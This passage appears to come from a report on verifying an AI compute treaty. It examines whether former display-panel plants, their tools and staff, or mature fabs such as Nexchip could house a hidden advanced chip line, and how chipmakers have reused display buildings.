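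Polishing also makes the surface flat enough for the next exposure. An immersion scanner's image stays sharp over a height of only about 100 nm. Without polishing, the bumps from each layer of wiring would add up until the scanner couldn't focus on the whole surface. Display scanners have a much greater depth of focus, so display makers don't need to polish each layer.

### Familiar suppliers, different models

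The same companies often supply both chipmakers and display makers. Applied Materials describes itself as a supplier for virtually every new chip and advanced display. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, has sold etching and resist-coating machines to both, and Nikon and Canon have sold lithography machines to both. A verifier who sees an Applied Materials crate or a Tokyo Electron engineer at a display plant therefore learns almost nothing about whether the plant is making chips.

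A tool's model is much more informative than its manufacturer. Applied Materials sells sputtering machines for wafers as Endura, while its display machines have been sold as AKT. An Endura at a display plant would need an explanation, such as a declared line for microdisplays on silicon. A copper polisher or a silicon epitaxy reactor for 300 mm wafers would be even harder to explain.

Verifiers would therefore need suppliers to report the model and serial number of each machine, where they installed it and which spare parts they sent later. This works only if suppliers cooperate. A state with its own toolmakers could order them to file false reports, and Naura, a large Chinese toolmaker, also serves both the display and chip industries. On site, inspectors could easily distinguish the two kinds of machine, because one for display glass needs an opening at least a metre and a half wide, while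 one for wafers has small ports that fit boxes of 25 wafers.

### Which skills transfer

Display and chip engineers often have the same education and differ in what they learn at work. Samsung Electronics' *2026년하반기 3급신입사원채용* (2026), a recruitment notice, lists degrees in electronics, materials, chemistry, mechanical engineering and physics for process jobs in the company's chip division. Samsung Display, the group's panel maker, lists the same subjects for its process jobs.

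Much of that experience is useful in either industry. Display staff know how to dress, move and handle materials in a cleanroom. Maintenance technicians understand vacuum pumps, plasma power supplies and toxic-gas alarms, although they would have to learn new machines. Facilities engineers could run much of the power, cooling, water and exhaust equipment with little retraining. Samsung Display also recruits specialists in yield, inspection and measurement, who trace faults to one machine or batch using much the same statistics as chipmakers.

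Process integration is harder to transfer. Integration engineers decide the order of the steps and make sure each one leaves the wafer ready for the next. In a recruitment advertisement, TSMC (2026) says that this work starts with transistor design, continues with developing a manufacturable process, and includes test structures for evaluating it. Display companies have integration engineers too, but their processes use 5 to 15 masks and far fewer steps than those for advanced chips.

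The length of the process makes a big difference. Suppose that every step succeeds 99.9% of the time:

- 100 steps: 0.999^100 ≈ 90% of products survive
- 1,000 steps: 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37% survive

For 90% to survive 1,000 steps, each step has to succeed about 99.99% of the time, so a failure rate that is acceptable on the shorter line has to fall tenfold. Real steps also affect one another. An etch that looks perfect when an engineer measures it may cause a leak that appears only after several more layers.

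Engineers also learn more slowly on a logic line. A display line can finish a simple array in days, but an advanced wafer takes about three months. An engineer who changes an early step therefore sees the effect on finished chips at most about four times a year. Fabs speed up learning by running test wafers through short sections of the process, but they still need people who know which of these tests predict the final result.

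Advanced patterning and nanometre measurement are also largely new to display staff. An engineer who has aligned display layers to within 300 nm has no experience finding the cause of a 2 nm error. In a chip fab, errors of that size can come from the electron microscope itself or from the patterns it measures.

Written instructions don't fully replace experience, even in the display industry. *The Process of Technology Introduction and the Result of Development* (Tabata and Chuang, 2010) examines how LCD manufacturing spread. Japanese companies took experimental technology from the American firm RCA and developed mass-production methods that depended on tacit knowledge, or skills that are hard to write down. Taiwanese companies then acquired those methods from the Japanese companies and turned them into standard procedures. Tabata and Chuang attribute the different results in the two countries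 partly to relations between companies and to how freely people changed jobs.

### Where display workers have gone

The best-documented staff transfers from displays to chips are Samsung's. In August 2020, as Samsung Display prepared to stop making LCDs, it sent 200 to 300 employees to Samsung Electronics' chip complex at Pyeongtaek, according to Lee's *Over 200 Samsung Display Employees Reassigned to Electronics Semiconductor Division*. They included equipment and production staff, mostly below manager level. The chip division interviewed them and planned to train them before they started work.

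TheElec, a Korean electronics news site, reported a second round soon afterwards, in which hundreds more workers were expected to move. IANS's *Samsung to relocate workers of closed TV LCD biz to chip unit* (2022) puts the number moved in August and December 2020 at around 200 to 400 in total, and reports a plan to move 300 more in 2022. TheElec's *Samsung Display have surplus of employees from LCD exit* adds that the 2022 jobs were in chip packaging and were open only to people aged 37 or under.

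Samsung evidently thought display workers were worth retraining, but it chose mostly junior people and placed them among thousands of experienced chip engineers. Many went to packaging, where the wiring is much coarser than on a chip. SamMobile (2020) reports that Samsung also moved some display staff to its biologics company, which makes medicines. This suggests that Samsung valued their general experience of clean, tightly controlled production as well as their knowledge of transistors.

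Samsung's 2020 transfer excluded people who had moved from Samsung Electronics to Samsung Display in 2014, according to Lee. This matters more to a verifier, because it means a display plant may already employ some former chip engineers, although six years away from chipmaking is a long time in such a fast-moving industry.

When Taiwanese panel makers have closed plants, they have mostly moved the staff to their other sites or dismissed them. AUO shut two lines in Tainan in 2023, which affected about 200 people. Taipei Times (2023) reports that about half accepted severance pay and the others moved to other AUO sites. Innolux, AUO's main local rival, gradually moved the staff of its closed Fab 4 to its other plants, according to TrendForce.

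More sales have followed the same pattern. Kuo and Chen report in *Display makers exit old LCD plants as chipmakers hunt cleanrooms* that Innolux planned to clear people and equipment from two more plants by September 2026. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, says such plants are valuable for their cleanrooms, power, water treatment and waste systems. Some of the displaced engineers have probably found jobs at chipmakers on their own, but the buyers wanted the buildings and had their own machines and process teams.

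Samsung's transfers suggest that maintenance and production workers can become useful within months of starting retraining. TSMC's Arizona fab is a better guide for process engineers, who take longer to retrain. TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan, typically for 12 to 18 months, to learn a process already running there. Staff at a hidden line without a parent fab could not train this way.

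### How many logic engineers a small line would need

Japan's experience suggests that a country can have many display engineers and still lack logic engineers. Rapidus, a government-backed company founded in 2022, set out to make 2 nm chips when Japan's most advanced logic line was at about 40 nm. Japan had made LCDs for decades, but Reuters' *Rapidus hunts for engineers to help Japan regain faded chip glory* (2023) describes the company searching for engineers among industry veterans and abroad. Other chip companies were hiring too. Chiang and Chen's *TSMC and Rapidus fabs fuel semiconductor talent shortage in Japan* cites a recruiter's survey in which demand for chip engineers in fiscal 2022 was 3.8 times the 2017 level.

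The number of specialities gives a rough minimum for the staff of a hidden line. In another advertisement, TSMC (2026) lists six groups that a process engineer may work with: device, integration, yield, lithography, etching and thin films. A complete line also needs specialists in doping and heat treatment, in polishing and plating, in cleaning, and in measurement, which brings the total to ten specialities.

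A fab runs 168 hours a week. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If each speciality also has three people working on improvements, and integration and yield share 20 more, the line needs:

10 × (5 + 3) + 20 = 100 experienced engineers

This assumes that the line copies a process that its engineers have already run elsewhere. A line that has to develop its own process, or struggles with poor yields, might need ten people on shifts and ten on development in each speciality, plus 50 more for integration and yield:

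10 × (10 + 10) + 50 = 250

These staffing levels are guesses, but they seem reasonable compared with other companies' figures. A report from about late 2023 on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, said Rapidus had around 250 employees, some of them training at IBM's laboratories in New York State. Rapidus was attempting a harder process than 7 nm, but it had IBM's help and was not yet running a fab. Rapidus announced its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025, almost three years after its founding.

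Taipei Times (2017) reports that TSMC, a much larger operation, wanted 3,000 to 4,000 engineers that year as it expanded 10 nm production, and expected most of them to work at the site that made those chips. If these recruits supported another 50,000 wafers a month, which is also a guess, a line making 5,000 a month would need 300 to 400 engineers in proportion. Not all of them would need previous experience. Another TSMC job advertisement, *Process Integration Engineer (Hsinchu)* (2026), lists a master's degree as the minimum and a year's experience in integration as only a preference. But TSMC can train beginners because it has so many experienced staff.

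Yield problems could push the number above 250. Fan and Li's *Samsung reportedly reassigns 2,000 engineers to Pyeongtaek* describes Korean reports that Samsung moved 2,000 engineers partly to improve yields of advanced memory chips. Samsung denied the reports, and its memory business is far larger than the hidden line, but the reports show that people who follow the industry found a large transfer of engineers to fix a yield problem plausible.

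The display plant could supply most of the other workers. TheElec reported that Samsung Display's last LCD line employed about 1,000 people shortly before it closed. That is probably more than enough to fill the maintenance, facilities and production jobs on a chip line making 5,000 wafers a month.

The 100 to 250 experienced engineers would have to come from outside the display plant. Most large display plants are in China, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and each of these places has a company that makes advanced logic or is preparing to. A hidden line there could draw on that company's staff instead of retraining display engineers as logic specialists, though the logic engineers' colleagues might notice they had left.

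## What chipmakers have done with former display plants

A display plant would mainly contribute its shell to a hidden line. Chipmakers have bought a number of display plants, and what they did with them helps show how useful such a shell is. Most became sites for packaging or testing chips, and one became a wafer fab for chips far less advanced than 7 nm.

### The display plant that became a wafer fab

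Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker that specialises in older processes, agreed in April 2021 to buy the panel maker AUO's L3B plant in Hsinchu. Digitimes reported that VIS would convert the LCD line into a fab for 200 mm wafers, the size that chipmakers used before 300 mm. According to SemiMedia's *VIS acquires AUO's fab to expand production capacity of 200mm* (2021), the plant covers 48,432 m² and VIS planned to make about 40,000 wafers a month there.

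VIS paid NT$905 million, or about $32.5 million, which is very little for a factory. The building accounted for about NT$789 million and its attached equipment for NT$113 million, according to AUO's announcement to the stock exchange, as reported by the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes. AUO expected a gain of NT$703 million on the sale, so it had already written the plant down to less than a quarter of the sale price.

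SemiMedia's *VIS completes the acquisition of AUO's L3B fab* (2022) reports that VIS took over the plant on 1 January 2022 as its fifth fab. Later in 2022, VIS's chairman, Leuh Fang, said the company was operating five 200 mm fabs and that Fab 5 could still produce more.

VIS bought the display building that became Fab 5 for the price of a few wafer scanners, but the fab had spare capacity because VIS couldn't easily get the tools to fill it. Hardly anyone was making new 200 mm equipment by then, and according to Taipei Times (2021), VIS calculated that the cost of such equipment had more than doubled in two years. A state equipping a hidden line would probably find tools even harder to get, since it would need immersion scanners.

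L3B is close in size to the hidden line of 5,000 wafers a month, which would need an estimated 57,000 to 86,000 m² including support space. But L3B's planned output is much higher. Its 40,000 smaller wafers a month have the same area as about 17,800 wafers of 300 mm, so L3B needs only a quarter to a sixth as much floor space per unit of silicon, mostly because its process has fewer steps.

The conversion is also some evidence about how little display-plant floors vibrate. VIS's finest process has features of about 110 nm, and Daeil's table of vibration curves pairs details of that size with VC-D. If Fab 5 runs that process, either L3B's floor was already better than the VC-C usual for display lithography or VIS improved it. VC-D is at the loose end of what a 7 nm line requires. But VIS may run only coarser processes at Fab 5, in which case the floor might be no better than an ordinary display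 plant's.

VIS reportedly considered converting another display plant, AUO's in Singapore, to make chips on larger, 12-inch wafers. Despite its title, *VIS Acquires AUO's Singapore Plant for Advanced 12-inch Fab on Auto Chip* (TrendForce, 2023) describes only reported talks, which neither company had confirmed. The plant made polysilicon panels on Gen 4.5 glass and employed about 500 people. AUO was already moving equipment from it back to Taiwan.

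VIS is now equipping a 300 mm fab in a new building in Singapore. VIS and the Dutch chipmaker NXP broke ground on it in December 2024, and Taipei Times (2024) puts the investment at $7.8 billion. The one company known to have turned a display plant into a wafer fab therefore chose new construction for its next and much larger project. This is some evidence against reusing display plants, but the owner of a project this large has good reason to want a building designed for it.

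### Innolux's Fab 4 and TSMC

The best documented of the recent sales is that of Fab 4 in Tainan, a Gen 5.5 plant that Innolux closed at the end of 2023. TrendForce's *Innolux Sells 5.5G Factory in Tainan, Continuing Its Path Toward Transformation* (2024) explains that Taiwan's smaller-generation lines were becoming less competitive as rivals added capacity for larger glass.

TSMC agreed to buy Innolux's Tainan plant on 15 August 2024. Its regulatory filing, summarised in Evertiq's *TSMC acquires Innolux's 5.5G factory in Tainan*, gives a building area of 317,444 m² and a price of NT$17.14 billion (about $531 million). That is about $1,670 per square metre, two and a half times the rate VIS paid for L3B. The hidden line and its support space would take up between a fifth and just over a quarter of the floor area.

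TSMC did not say at first what it would do there. Taipei Times (2024) mentioned two possible uses, panel-level packaging and an expansion of CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), TSMC's packaging method for joining AI processors to their memory. CoWoS capacity was severely short, and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had told investors in June that the company was trying to more than double it in both 2024 and 2025.

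TSMC chose to use the plant for CoWoS packaging and renamed it AP8. TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025) dates the opening to 2 April 2025, less than eight months after the sale. The opening probably marked the arrival of equipment, since TrendForce had reported a few days earlier that installation would begin in April and that mass production could start in the second half of the year. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) had forecast only small-scale production by the end of 2025.

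By June 2026 the forecasts were much higher. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, forecast that AP8 would pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. TrendForce's earlier forecast for all of TSMC's CoWoS plants was 90,000 a month by the end of that year. If both are about right, a former LCD plant would then be doing more than two-fifths of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which most of the world's AI chips depend on.

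CoWoS is a form of packaging, but it shares some steps with front-end work. TSMC mounts the processor and memory on a layer of fine wiring, which it builds on 300 mm wafers by coating, exposure, etching and copper plating. The wiring is typically around a micrometre wide, however, and CoWoS adds no transistors. The floor of an ordinary display plant is suitable for features of that size, so TSMC may have been able to reuse much of it unchanged.

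AP8 therefore shows that the shell of a former display plant can house a large 300 mm wafer operation, along with the air, water, gas and transport systems it needs, but it is not evidence that the same floor could support a scanner printing 38 nm lines.

### Other sales

Micron, the American memory maker, also wanted Fab 4. TrendForce reports that TSMC outbid it. Micron then turned to two AUO plants in Tainan, according to Focus Taiwan. Later that August, AUO agreed to sell Micron a group of properties, including those two, for about NT$8.1 billion ($250 million). The Tainan plants had made colour filters until AUO closed them in 2023, so they had never contained a transistor line.

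Micron bought the former AUO plants for wafer testing, which comes after the front end, the stage where transistors are built. The industry sometimes calls this "front-end wafer testing", which is easy to misread as fabrication. Micron builds the transistors in its fabs elsewhere in Taiwan and would only test them at the former AUO plants.

In 2026 TSMC bought two more AUO plants, L7 and L5C. AUO closed its Tainan plants a year before selling them, but these two are still making panels. Production should end at one in April 2027 and at the other in September 2027. A plant can therefore keep making displays for over a year after the industry learns that a chipmaker will take it over. The two plants don't yet add to the evidence about shells, because no chipmaker has refitted them.

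Powertech, ASE and ASE's subsidiary SPIL, which package and test chips for other companies, have also bought display plants. So has Quanta, which builds servers.

| Buyer | Main business | Use of the former display plant | Transistors made there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIS | Chips on older processes | 200 mm wafer fab | Yes |
| TSMC (Fab 4) | Advanced chips | CoWoS packaging | No |
| TSMC (L7 and L5C) | Advanced chips | Panels until 2027 | Not yet refitted |
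| Micron | Memory chips | Wafer testing | No |
| Powertech | Packaging and testing | Packaging | No |
| ASE | Packaging and testing | Packaging and testing | No |
| SPIL | Packaging and testing | Packaging and testing | No |
| Quanta | Servers | Server production | No |
| Renesas (under consideration) | Chips for cars and industry | 300 mm wafer fab | Yes, if it goes ahead |

Four of these buyers don't run front-end fabs, so their purchases aren't evidence either way about whether a display plant could house one.

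### Two plans in Japan

The last plant in the table, Sharp's Kameyama No. 2, could become the most useful case. It was once famous for television panels and later made small and midsize LCDs. Sharp gave up in February on selling the plant to its Taiwanese parent, Hon Hai, and suspended production there at the end of October 2026. *Renesas to Buy Sharp Plant in Central Japan* (2026), a report from the news agency Jiji Press, cites people familiar with the matter who say that the Japanese chipmaker Renesas plans to buy the plant for around 70 billion yen. Renesas says it has made no final decision.

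The "semiconductors for artificial intelligence" that Jiji says Renesas would make appear to be chips that AI servers need, but not the processors that do the computing. IT之家's *消息称瑞萨电子拟斥资700亿日元收购夏普三重二厂，改建为半导体晶圆厂* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Nikkei Asia report, describes a 300 mm front-end line for chips that regulate power and chips that connect memory modules to the rest of a computer.

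If that account is right and Renesas goes ahead, the Kameyama plan is therefore for front-end work. It would be a closer parallel to the hidden line than L3B, because the wafers are 300 mm across and the building is larger and newer. The chips would still be far from 7 nm, since Renesas has generally made nothing finer than about 40 nm in its own fabs and has bought more advanced chips from TSMC and others. But if Renesas built a 40 nm line at Kameyama, rather than one for power chips alone, it would have to solve much of the floor problem that a hidden 7 nm line would face, because the finest layers at 40 nm need immersion scanners.

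Micron's reported interest in a closed Japan Display plant is weaker evidence because it does not establish that Micron would make wafers there. Micron also needs space for testing and packaging, and in Taiwan it used display plants for testing. For front-end work in Japan, it is building from the ground up. Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026) describes a first phase of about 300,000 square feet (28,000 m²) for advanced memory.

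### How much time and money a shell saves

Chipmakers buy these buildings mainly to save time. TrendForce's supply-chain sources say that TSMC's main reason for buying Fab 4 was to avoid a slow environmental assessment, and that the plant needed only internal changes. By contrast, TSMC had to build its packaging plant in Chiayi from scratch.

| Project | Building | Start | Ready for tools, or tools arriving | Production |
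|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIS Fab 5 | Display plant | Sale agreed April 2021, handover January 2022 | – | Running in 2022 |
| TSMC AP8 | Display plant | Sale agreed August 2024 | April 2025 | Forecast for late 2025 |
| Tower, Arai | Closed chip fab | Announced July 2026 | – | Late 2027 |
| VIS and NXP, Singapore | New | Ground broken December 2024 | More than 200 tools in by May 2026 | Early 2027 |
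| Micron, Hiroshima | New | Ground broken July 2026 | Second half of 2028 | – |

TSMC moved the first tools into its former display plant less than eight months after the sale. VIS and NXP had moved more than 200 tools into their new fab 17 months after breaking ground, according to Taipei Times, and Micron expects to wait at least two years in Hiroshima. Using an existing building therefore seems to save between several months and a year and a half. The saving would be smaller for a hidden 7 nm line, because its owner would have to rebuild the lithography bay before installing any scanners.

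Avoiding an environmental assessment matters less to a government than to a company, because a government can exempt its own projects. But it can leave the verifier with less information. An assessment for a new fab usually makes the site's planned power, water and chemical use public, while the sale and refitting of an existing building may leave little more than a stock-exchange filing. All the figures for Fab 4 and L3B come from disclosures that listed companies had to make to their shareholders, and a state that already owned the display plant would not have to make any.

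The money saved is small compared with the cost of the tools. IT之家 reports that equipment for Kameyama could cost Renesas hundreds of billions of yen, compared with 70 billion for the plant. Even if the tools cost only 200 billion yen, the low end of that range, the plant would cost about a third as much. TSMC paid $531 million for Fab 4, which is about 7% of what VIS and NXP are spending in Singapore and about 4–5% of the $10 billion to $15 billion that ASHRAE gives for a complete new fab.

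### Why so few became wafer fabs

A wafer fab has run in L3B since 2022, so a former display plant can house front-end work. These sales have led to only one completed conversion and one planned, even though the buyers include the world's most capable chipmaker, which could suggest that display plants are generally poorly suited to such work. The sales provide almost no evidence on whether a display plant could house an advanced logic fab.

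TSMC is the only buyer in the table that makes advanced logic. The others could not have put a 7 nm line in a display plant, however good the building was. The evidence about advanced logic is therefore limited to one company's choices. TSMC was short of packaging capacity in 2024, so it had strong reasons to use Fab 4 for packaging whether or not the floor was steady enough for logic.

TSMC also prefers to build its advanced fabs alike. Borecraft describes how the company runs several fabs with identical recipes and tooling so that engineers can quickly transfer a process from one to another. A converted display plant would have different column spacing and pipework from the other fabs. TSMC's newest processes depend on EUV machines, which are another reason to construct new buildings.

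Commercial chipmakers also have a financial reason to build new. Suppose a new advanced fab costs $10 billion, including $2 billion for the shell. Buying a display plant for $500 million and refitting it for another $500 million would save $1 billion, a tenth of the total. If vibration, contamination or a poor layout in the converted building then reduced output by a tenth, each chip would cost as much as in the new fab. These are round numbers, but they show that even a small defect in the building can cancel the savings.

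A state that wants secrecy would accept a loss of output that no listed company could justify to its shareholders, if the fab stayed hidden. If the hidden line lost a tenth of its output, for example, it would make 1.6 million good dies a year instead of 1.8 million. The scarcity of commercial conversions is therefore weak evidence of whether a covert one would work.

Chipmakers will reuse an old building for front-end work if it was a chip fab. James (2026) reports in *Tower Semiconductor revives shuttered Panasonic-era fab in $3 billion Japan photonics expansion* that Tower, an Israeli contract chipmaker, is reviving a fab at Arai in Japan that has been closed since 2022. Tower expects it to be ready by late 2027 to make chips that carry data as light, on 300 mm wafers. If display shells were just as good, one might expect more chipmakers to have used them for front-end work, particularly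 as so many have come up for sale. This is only modest evidence against display shells, because Tower already knew the site and a former fab has the right pipes in roughly the right places.

Price may also have kept front-end users away. VIS bought L3B in 2021 for about $670 per square metre. Three years later, the packaging shortage led TSMC, bidding against a rival, to pay two and a half times that rate for Fab 4. Makers of power chips and other cheap products could most easily tolerate a display plant's floor, but they are the least able to match such prices.

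No chipmaker has tried to refit a Gen 10.5 plant, the kind with the most room to hide a fab. These plants are mostly in China, and nearly all still make panels. Taiwan's panel makers are closing their older lines, and the completed conversions are of small-generation plants. The sales therefore provide no evidence about the floors of Gen 10.5 plants, which may be stiffer than those of the older ones.

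## Display companies that already handle wafers or package chips

Taiwan's panel makers can sell their older LCD factories to chip companies or keep them and package chips there themselves (Kuo, 2026, *Panel makers turn old fabs into AI-advanced packaging hubs*). Display companies that keep their plants for chip work are harder for an inspector to judge. A crate of 300 mm wafers would be strong evidence against an ordinary television-panel plant, but at these companies it may belong to an openly declared business.

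### Screens built on silicon wafers

Microdisplays, like those BOE planned to make in Beijing, are about the size of a postage stamp and are used in camera viewfinders, headsets and smart glasses. Lenses magnify them, so their pixels must be tiny. At 3,500 pixels per inch, a pixel is 7.3 µm wide and each of its three colours is a strip 2.4 µm wide. The circuit under each strip needs several transistors, but a display scanner that prints 1.5 µm lines could hardly fit even one transistor in that width. Microdisplay makers therefore build the circuits on silicon wafers.

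A chip fab first builds the backplane, a wafer with ordinary transistors and wiring for every pixel. For an OLED microdisplay, the display maker then puts a metal electrode over each pixel circuit and evaporates organic layers onto the wafer, as an OLED line does on glass. It adds a transparent upper electrode and a seal, usually prints colour filters on top, and saws the wafer into displays. A liquid-crystal microdisplay has tiny mirrors instead of glowing pixels, and a separate lamp supplies the light. Its maker fixes a glass cover a few micrometres above the mirrors and fills the gap with liquid crystal.

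Sony makes OLED microdisplays in Japan. In China, SeeYA has a 300 mm line in Hefei, and BOE has a plant in Kunming as well as the conversion it planned in Beijing. The South Korean company Samsung Display bought eMagin, an American maker, in 2023.

The backplane of an OLED microdisplay doesn't need an advanced process. Nexchip, a contract chipmaker in Hefei, was testing 110 nm chips for high-resolution OLED microdisplays in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Report 2026*. A fab can print features of that size without immersion scanners.

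Display companies usually buy their backplanes from a chipmaker, so their plants need machines that take 300 mm wafers but very few front-end tools. They do need some lithography to shape the electrodes and colour filters. These features are a micrometre or more wide, so an older wafer machine with a mercury lamp can print them. A lithography machine for 300 mm wafers may therefore have an ordinary use at a microdisplay plant, but display production would not explain an immersion scanner. It also would not explain a furnace that heats wafers to 1,000 °C, because the organic layers would not survive that temperature.

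An inspector could ask who bought a line's displays, which is a better check than floor area because BOE's planned Beijing line is close in size to the hidden line's cleanroom. A 300 mm wafer holds about 95 displays that are 24 mm square, so a line that starts 5,000 wafers a month would make up to 5.7 million displays a year, enough for more than 2.8 million headsets with two displays each.

### Nexchip, from driver chips to general logic

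Every panel needs driver chips, which set the voltages that control its pixels. Nexchip began by making these chips. The Next Web's *China's Nexchip seeks up to $890m in Hong Kong share sale* reports that Hefei's government-owned investment arm and Taiwan's Powerchip founded the company in 2015. BOE's Gen 10.5 line is also in Hefei.

Driver chips give a company little reason to own an advanced fab. They have to handle much higher voltages than a processor, which requires thicker insulators and longer transistors. Nexchip's most advanced driver process in production, at 40 nm, runs its core logic at 1.1 volts but supports up to 32 volts for driving the panel.

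Nexchip has since moved into other products. The table gives each product's share of revenue, from Nexchip's draft prospectus (2026) and its interim report:

| Product | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display drivers | 84.8% | 67.5% | 58.1% | 53.2% |
| Image sensors | 6.0% | 17.3% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Power management | 6.0% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Logic, microcontrollers and others | 3.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% |

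Nexchip's processes have become finer too. It started at 150 to 110 nm and began mass production in 2017. Its finest process in mass production is now 40 nm, which, according to KrASIA's *China's Nexchip has global ambitions as legacy chips thrive in AI's shadow*, the industry has used for nearly two decades. The Next Web (2026) reports that Nexchip announced a complete 28 nm logic process in March 2026. By mid-2026, customers were trying out designs on it, and Nexchip was developing a 22 nm version.

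Nexchip is also building a fourth phase in Hefei for about $5.1 billion, according to The Next Web. It should make 55,000 wafers a month at 28 and 40 nm, and Nexchip planned to start installing equipment in the last quarter of 2026.

Nexchip is a chip fab, and an agreement should require its government to declare it. It openly makes chips on 300 mm wafers, with the full front-end sequence of doping, heating to as much as 1,050 °C and polishing. But a rule that applied only to fabs making 7 nm chips would leave Nexchip out, even though its new phase will need immersion scanners, which can also print 7 nm chips.

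A mature fab like Nexchip's would be a better place to hide advanced logic production than a display plant. It already has the services and many of the tools that production needs, and a legitimate reason to own immersion scanners. Nexchip had 5,738 employees in June 2026, including 1,938 in research and development, but it has never made chips at 7 nm.

Space would be a tighter constraint. Nexchip averaged 139,000 wafers a month in 2025 in buildings with about 387,000 m² of floor area, or 2.8 m² per monthly wafer. TSMC's Fab 18, which makes far more complex chips, has about four times as much space per monthly wafer. If the hidden line needed as much space per wafer as Fab 18, its 5,000 wafers a month would displace about 20,000 of Nexchip's ordinary wafers, or 15% of its output. Nexchip ran slightly above its design capacity in 2025, so its customers would notice the lost output. They would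 be less likely to notice if a new phase filled more slowly than planned.

Even 28 nm chips could matter under a strict agreement. Google used a 28 nm process for its first AI chip, the TPU of 2015. Its peak of 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second is about a twentieth of the H100's. The treaty draft sets a limit of 16 H100s. About 340 TPUs would match their combined peak, and two or three wafers could supply that many. This comparison overstates the TPU's usefulness, because it had slow memory and could run trained models but not train them. A newer design on the same process could do better.

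It would therefore be safer to require every 300 mm fab with immersion scanners to be declared, whatever it makes. This would add many mature fabs to the fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspections would cost more. A treaty body could visit the mature fabs less often and check mainly what their immersion scanners print.

### How panel-level packaging works

The contacts on an AI die can be about 40 µm apart, while those on a circuit board are hundreds of micrometres apart. A package connects the two sets of contacts with redistribution layers, thin layers of copper wiring that also link neighbouring chips. In fan-out packaging, the wiring extends beyond the edges of the die. Panel-level packaging builds the wiring on a rectangular panel instead of a round wafer.

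In the version called chip-last, the manufacturer finishes the wiring before adding any chips:

1. It coats a glass panel with a release film and sputters a very thin layer of copper on top.
2. It adds photoresist, exposes the wiring pattern and develops it, which leaves trenches where the wires will go.
3. It fills the trenches with copper by electroplating, strips the resist and etches away the thin copper between the wires.
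4. It covers the wires with an insulating polymer and opens small holes in it for connections to the next layer.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for each layer, with fresh thin copper each time, it solders tested dies and memory onto the wiring and moulds resin around them.
6. It separates the finished structure from the glass, adds solder balls and cuts out the packages.

The chip-first method embeds the dies in resin and builds the wiring over them. This is simpler, but the dies can shift as the resin hardens, and a fault in the wiring wastes a good die. The chip-last method suits expensive AI processors better because the manufacturer can test the wiring before attaching the processors to it.

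Display makers already know how to sputter, coat, expose and etch large panels. They have less experience plating thick copper and placing dies accurately. Their lithography is fine enough for much of the wiring. If contacts are 20 µm wide and spaced 40 µm center to center, four wires fit between them, with 2 µm for each wire and each space. A display scanner can print wires of that width, and an alignment error of 300 nm does little harm. The scanner's large depth of focus also helps, because panels covered in resin and copper tend to warp.

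The links between a processor and its memory may need finer wires than that. One solution is to embed a small silicon bridge with denser wiring under the edges of the two chips. A wafer fab has to make the bridge, but it can use an old process because the bridge may contain no transistors.

Rectangular panels become more attractive as packages grow. Suppose an AI package needs a wiring area of 100 by 100 mm. A 300 mm wafer has room for four. TSMC's proposed panel, at 310 by 310 mm, has only 36% more area than the wafer but fits nine, because it doesn't waste space at a curved edge. A panel of 620 by 670 mm fits 36.

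Packaging companies also want to use glass inside the finished package. According to DIGITIMES's *FOPLP率先量產、CoPoS接棒 玻璃封裝技術邁向新階段* (2026), today's resin-based substrates and silicon wiring layers are running into problems with cost, warping and efficiency as AI packages grow. A glass core is a stiff sheet that replaces the resin at the centre of the substrate. Manufacturers make thousands of tiny holes in it, usually with a laser and an acid etch, and line or fill them with copper to carry signals and power. These connections are called through-glass vias.

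### What display companies are packaging

DIGITIMES's *FOPLP戰局升溫* (2026) notes that panel makers' old lines handle larger glass than packaging companies do, which gives them an advantage in panel-level work. Innolux has gone furthest in using this advantage. Taipei Times reported that by 2023 it had converted a Gen 3.5 display plant to advanced chip packaging. Its first order was for satellite parts. Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reports that the work had low margins but established Innolux's reputation in the market.

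Innolux now aims to package and test AI chips. *群創攻先進封裝！首發Chip Last平台 2027年下半年拚量產* (陳, 2026) reports that the company has presented its first chip-last process, which uses panels of 620 by 670 mm and has wires and spaces as narrow as 2 µm. Innolux plans mass production in the second half of 2027. It offers to test the bare chips on the wafer, package them and test the finished product. For its chip-first process, it has built equipment that tests up to 64 chips at once.

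Innolux is fitting out existing display buildings as ready-to-use production lines so that customers can start sooner. A display site could therefore contain a packaging line whose customer decides what it makes, and inspectors would need to know who that customer is.

TSMC, the leading AI chipmaker, disclosed in June 2026 that it was developing glass-core substrates with Innolux for its next generation of packaging, according to TechNews' *面板廠變身封裝要角！群創打入台積電玻璃核心基板供應鏈，轉型 8 年終站上起跑點* (2026). Kuo (2026) reports in *Innolux 1H26 revenue hits 5-year high on auto, advanced packaging* that Innolux is entering the packaging supply chains of SpaceX and TSMC.

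AUO has been more cautious. In June it said it had worked on fan-out packaging for years but would stay out of that business for now and start with optical communications. By August its board had approved NT$8.64 billion (about $270 million) of spending that includes pilot lines for through-glass vias, redistribution layers and glass cores, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026). *AUO commits US$721M to TGV, glass core and CPO expansion* (Kuo, 2026) gives a much larger total that also covers co-packaged optics, which puts optical links inside a chip's package, so the two figures probably cover different sets of projects. AUO plans to reinvest money from its plant sales in new technologies, including AI-related ones.

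The Chinese project most relevant to a verifier belongs to HKC, the world's third-largest supplier of LCD panels. *HKC invests US$590M in advanced chip packaging to escape the LCD cycle* (Li, 2026) reports that HKC will spend 4 billion yuan on packaging and testing chips from 12-inch (300 mm) wafers. Such a plant could receive finished processor wafers every day as part of its normal business. Li adds that BOE and other Chinese display makers are also expanding into semiconductors. BOE's microdisplay line would also bring wafers into a display factory, but it would use them to make screens, not package processors.

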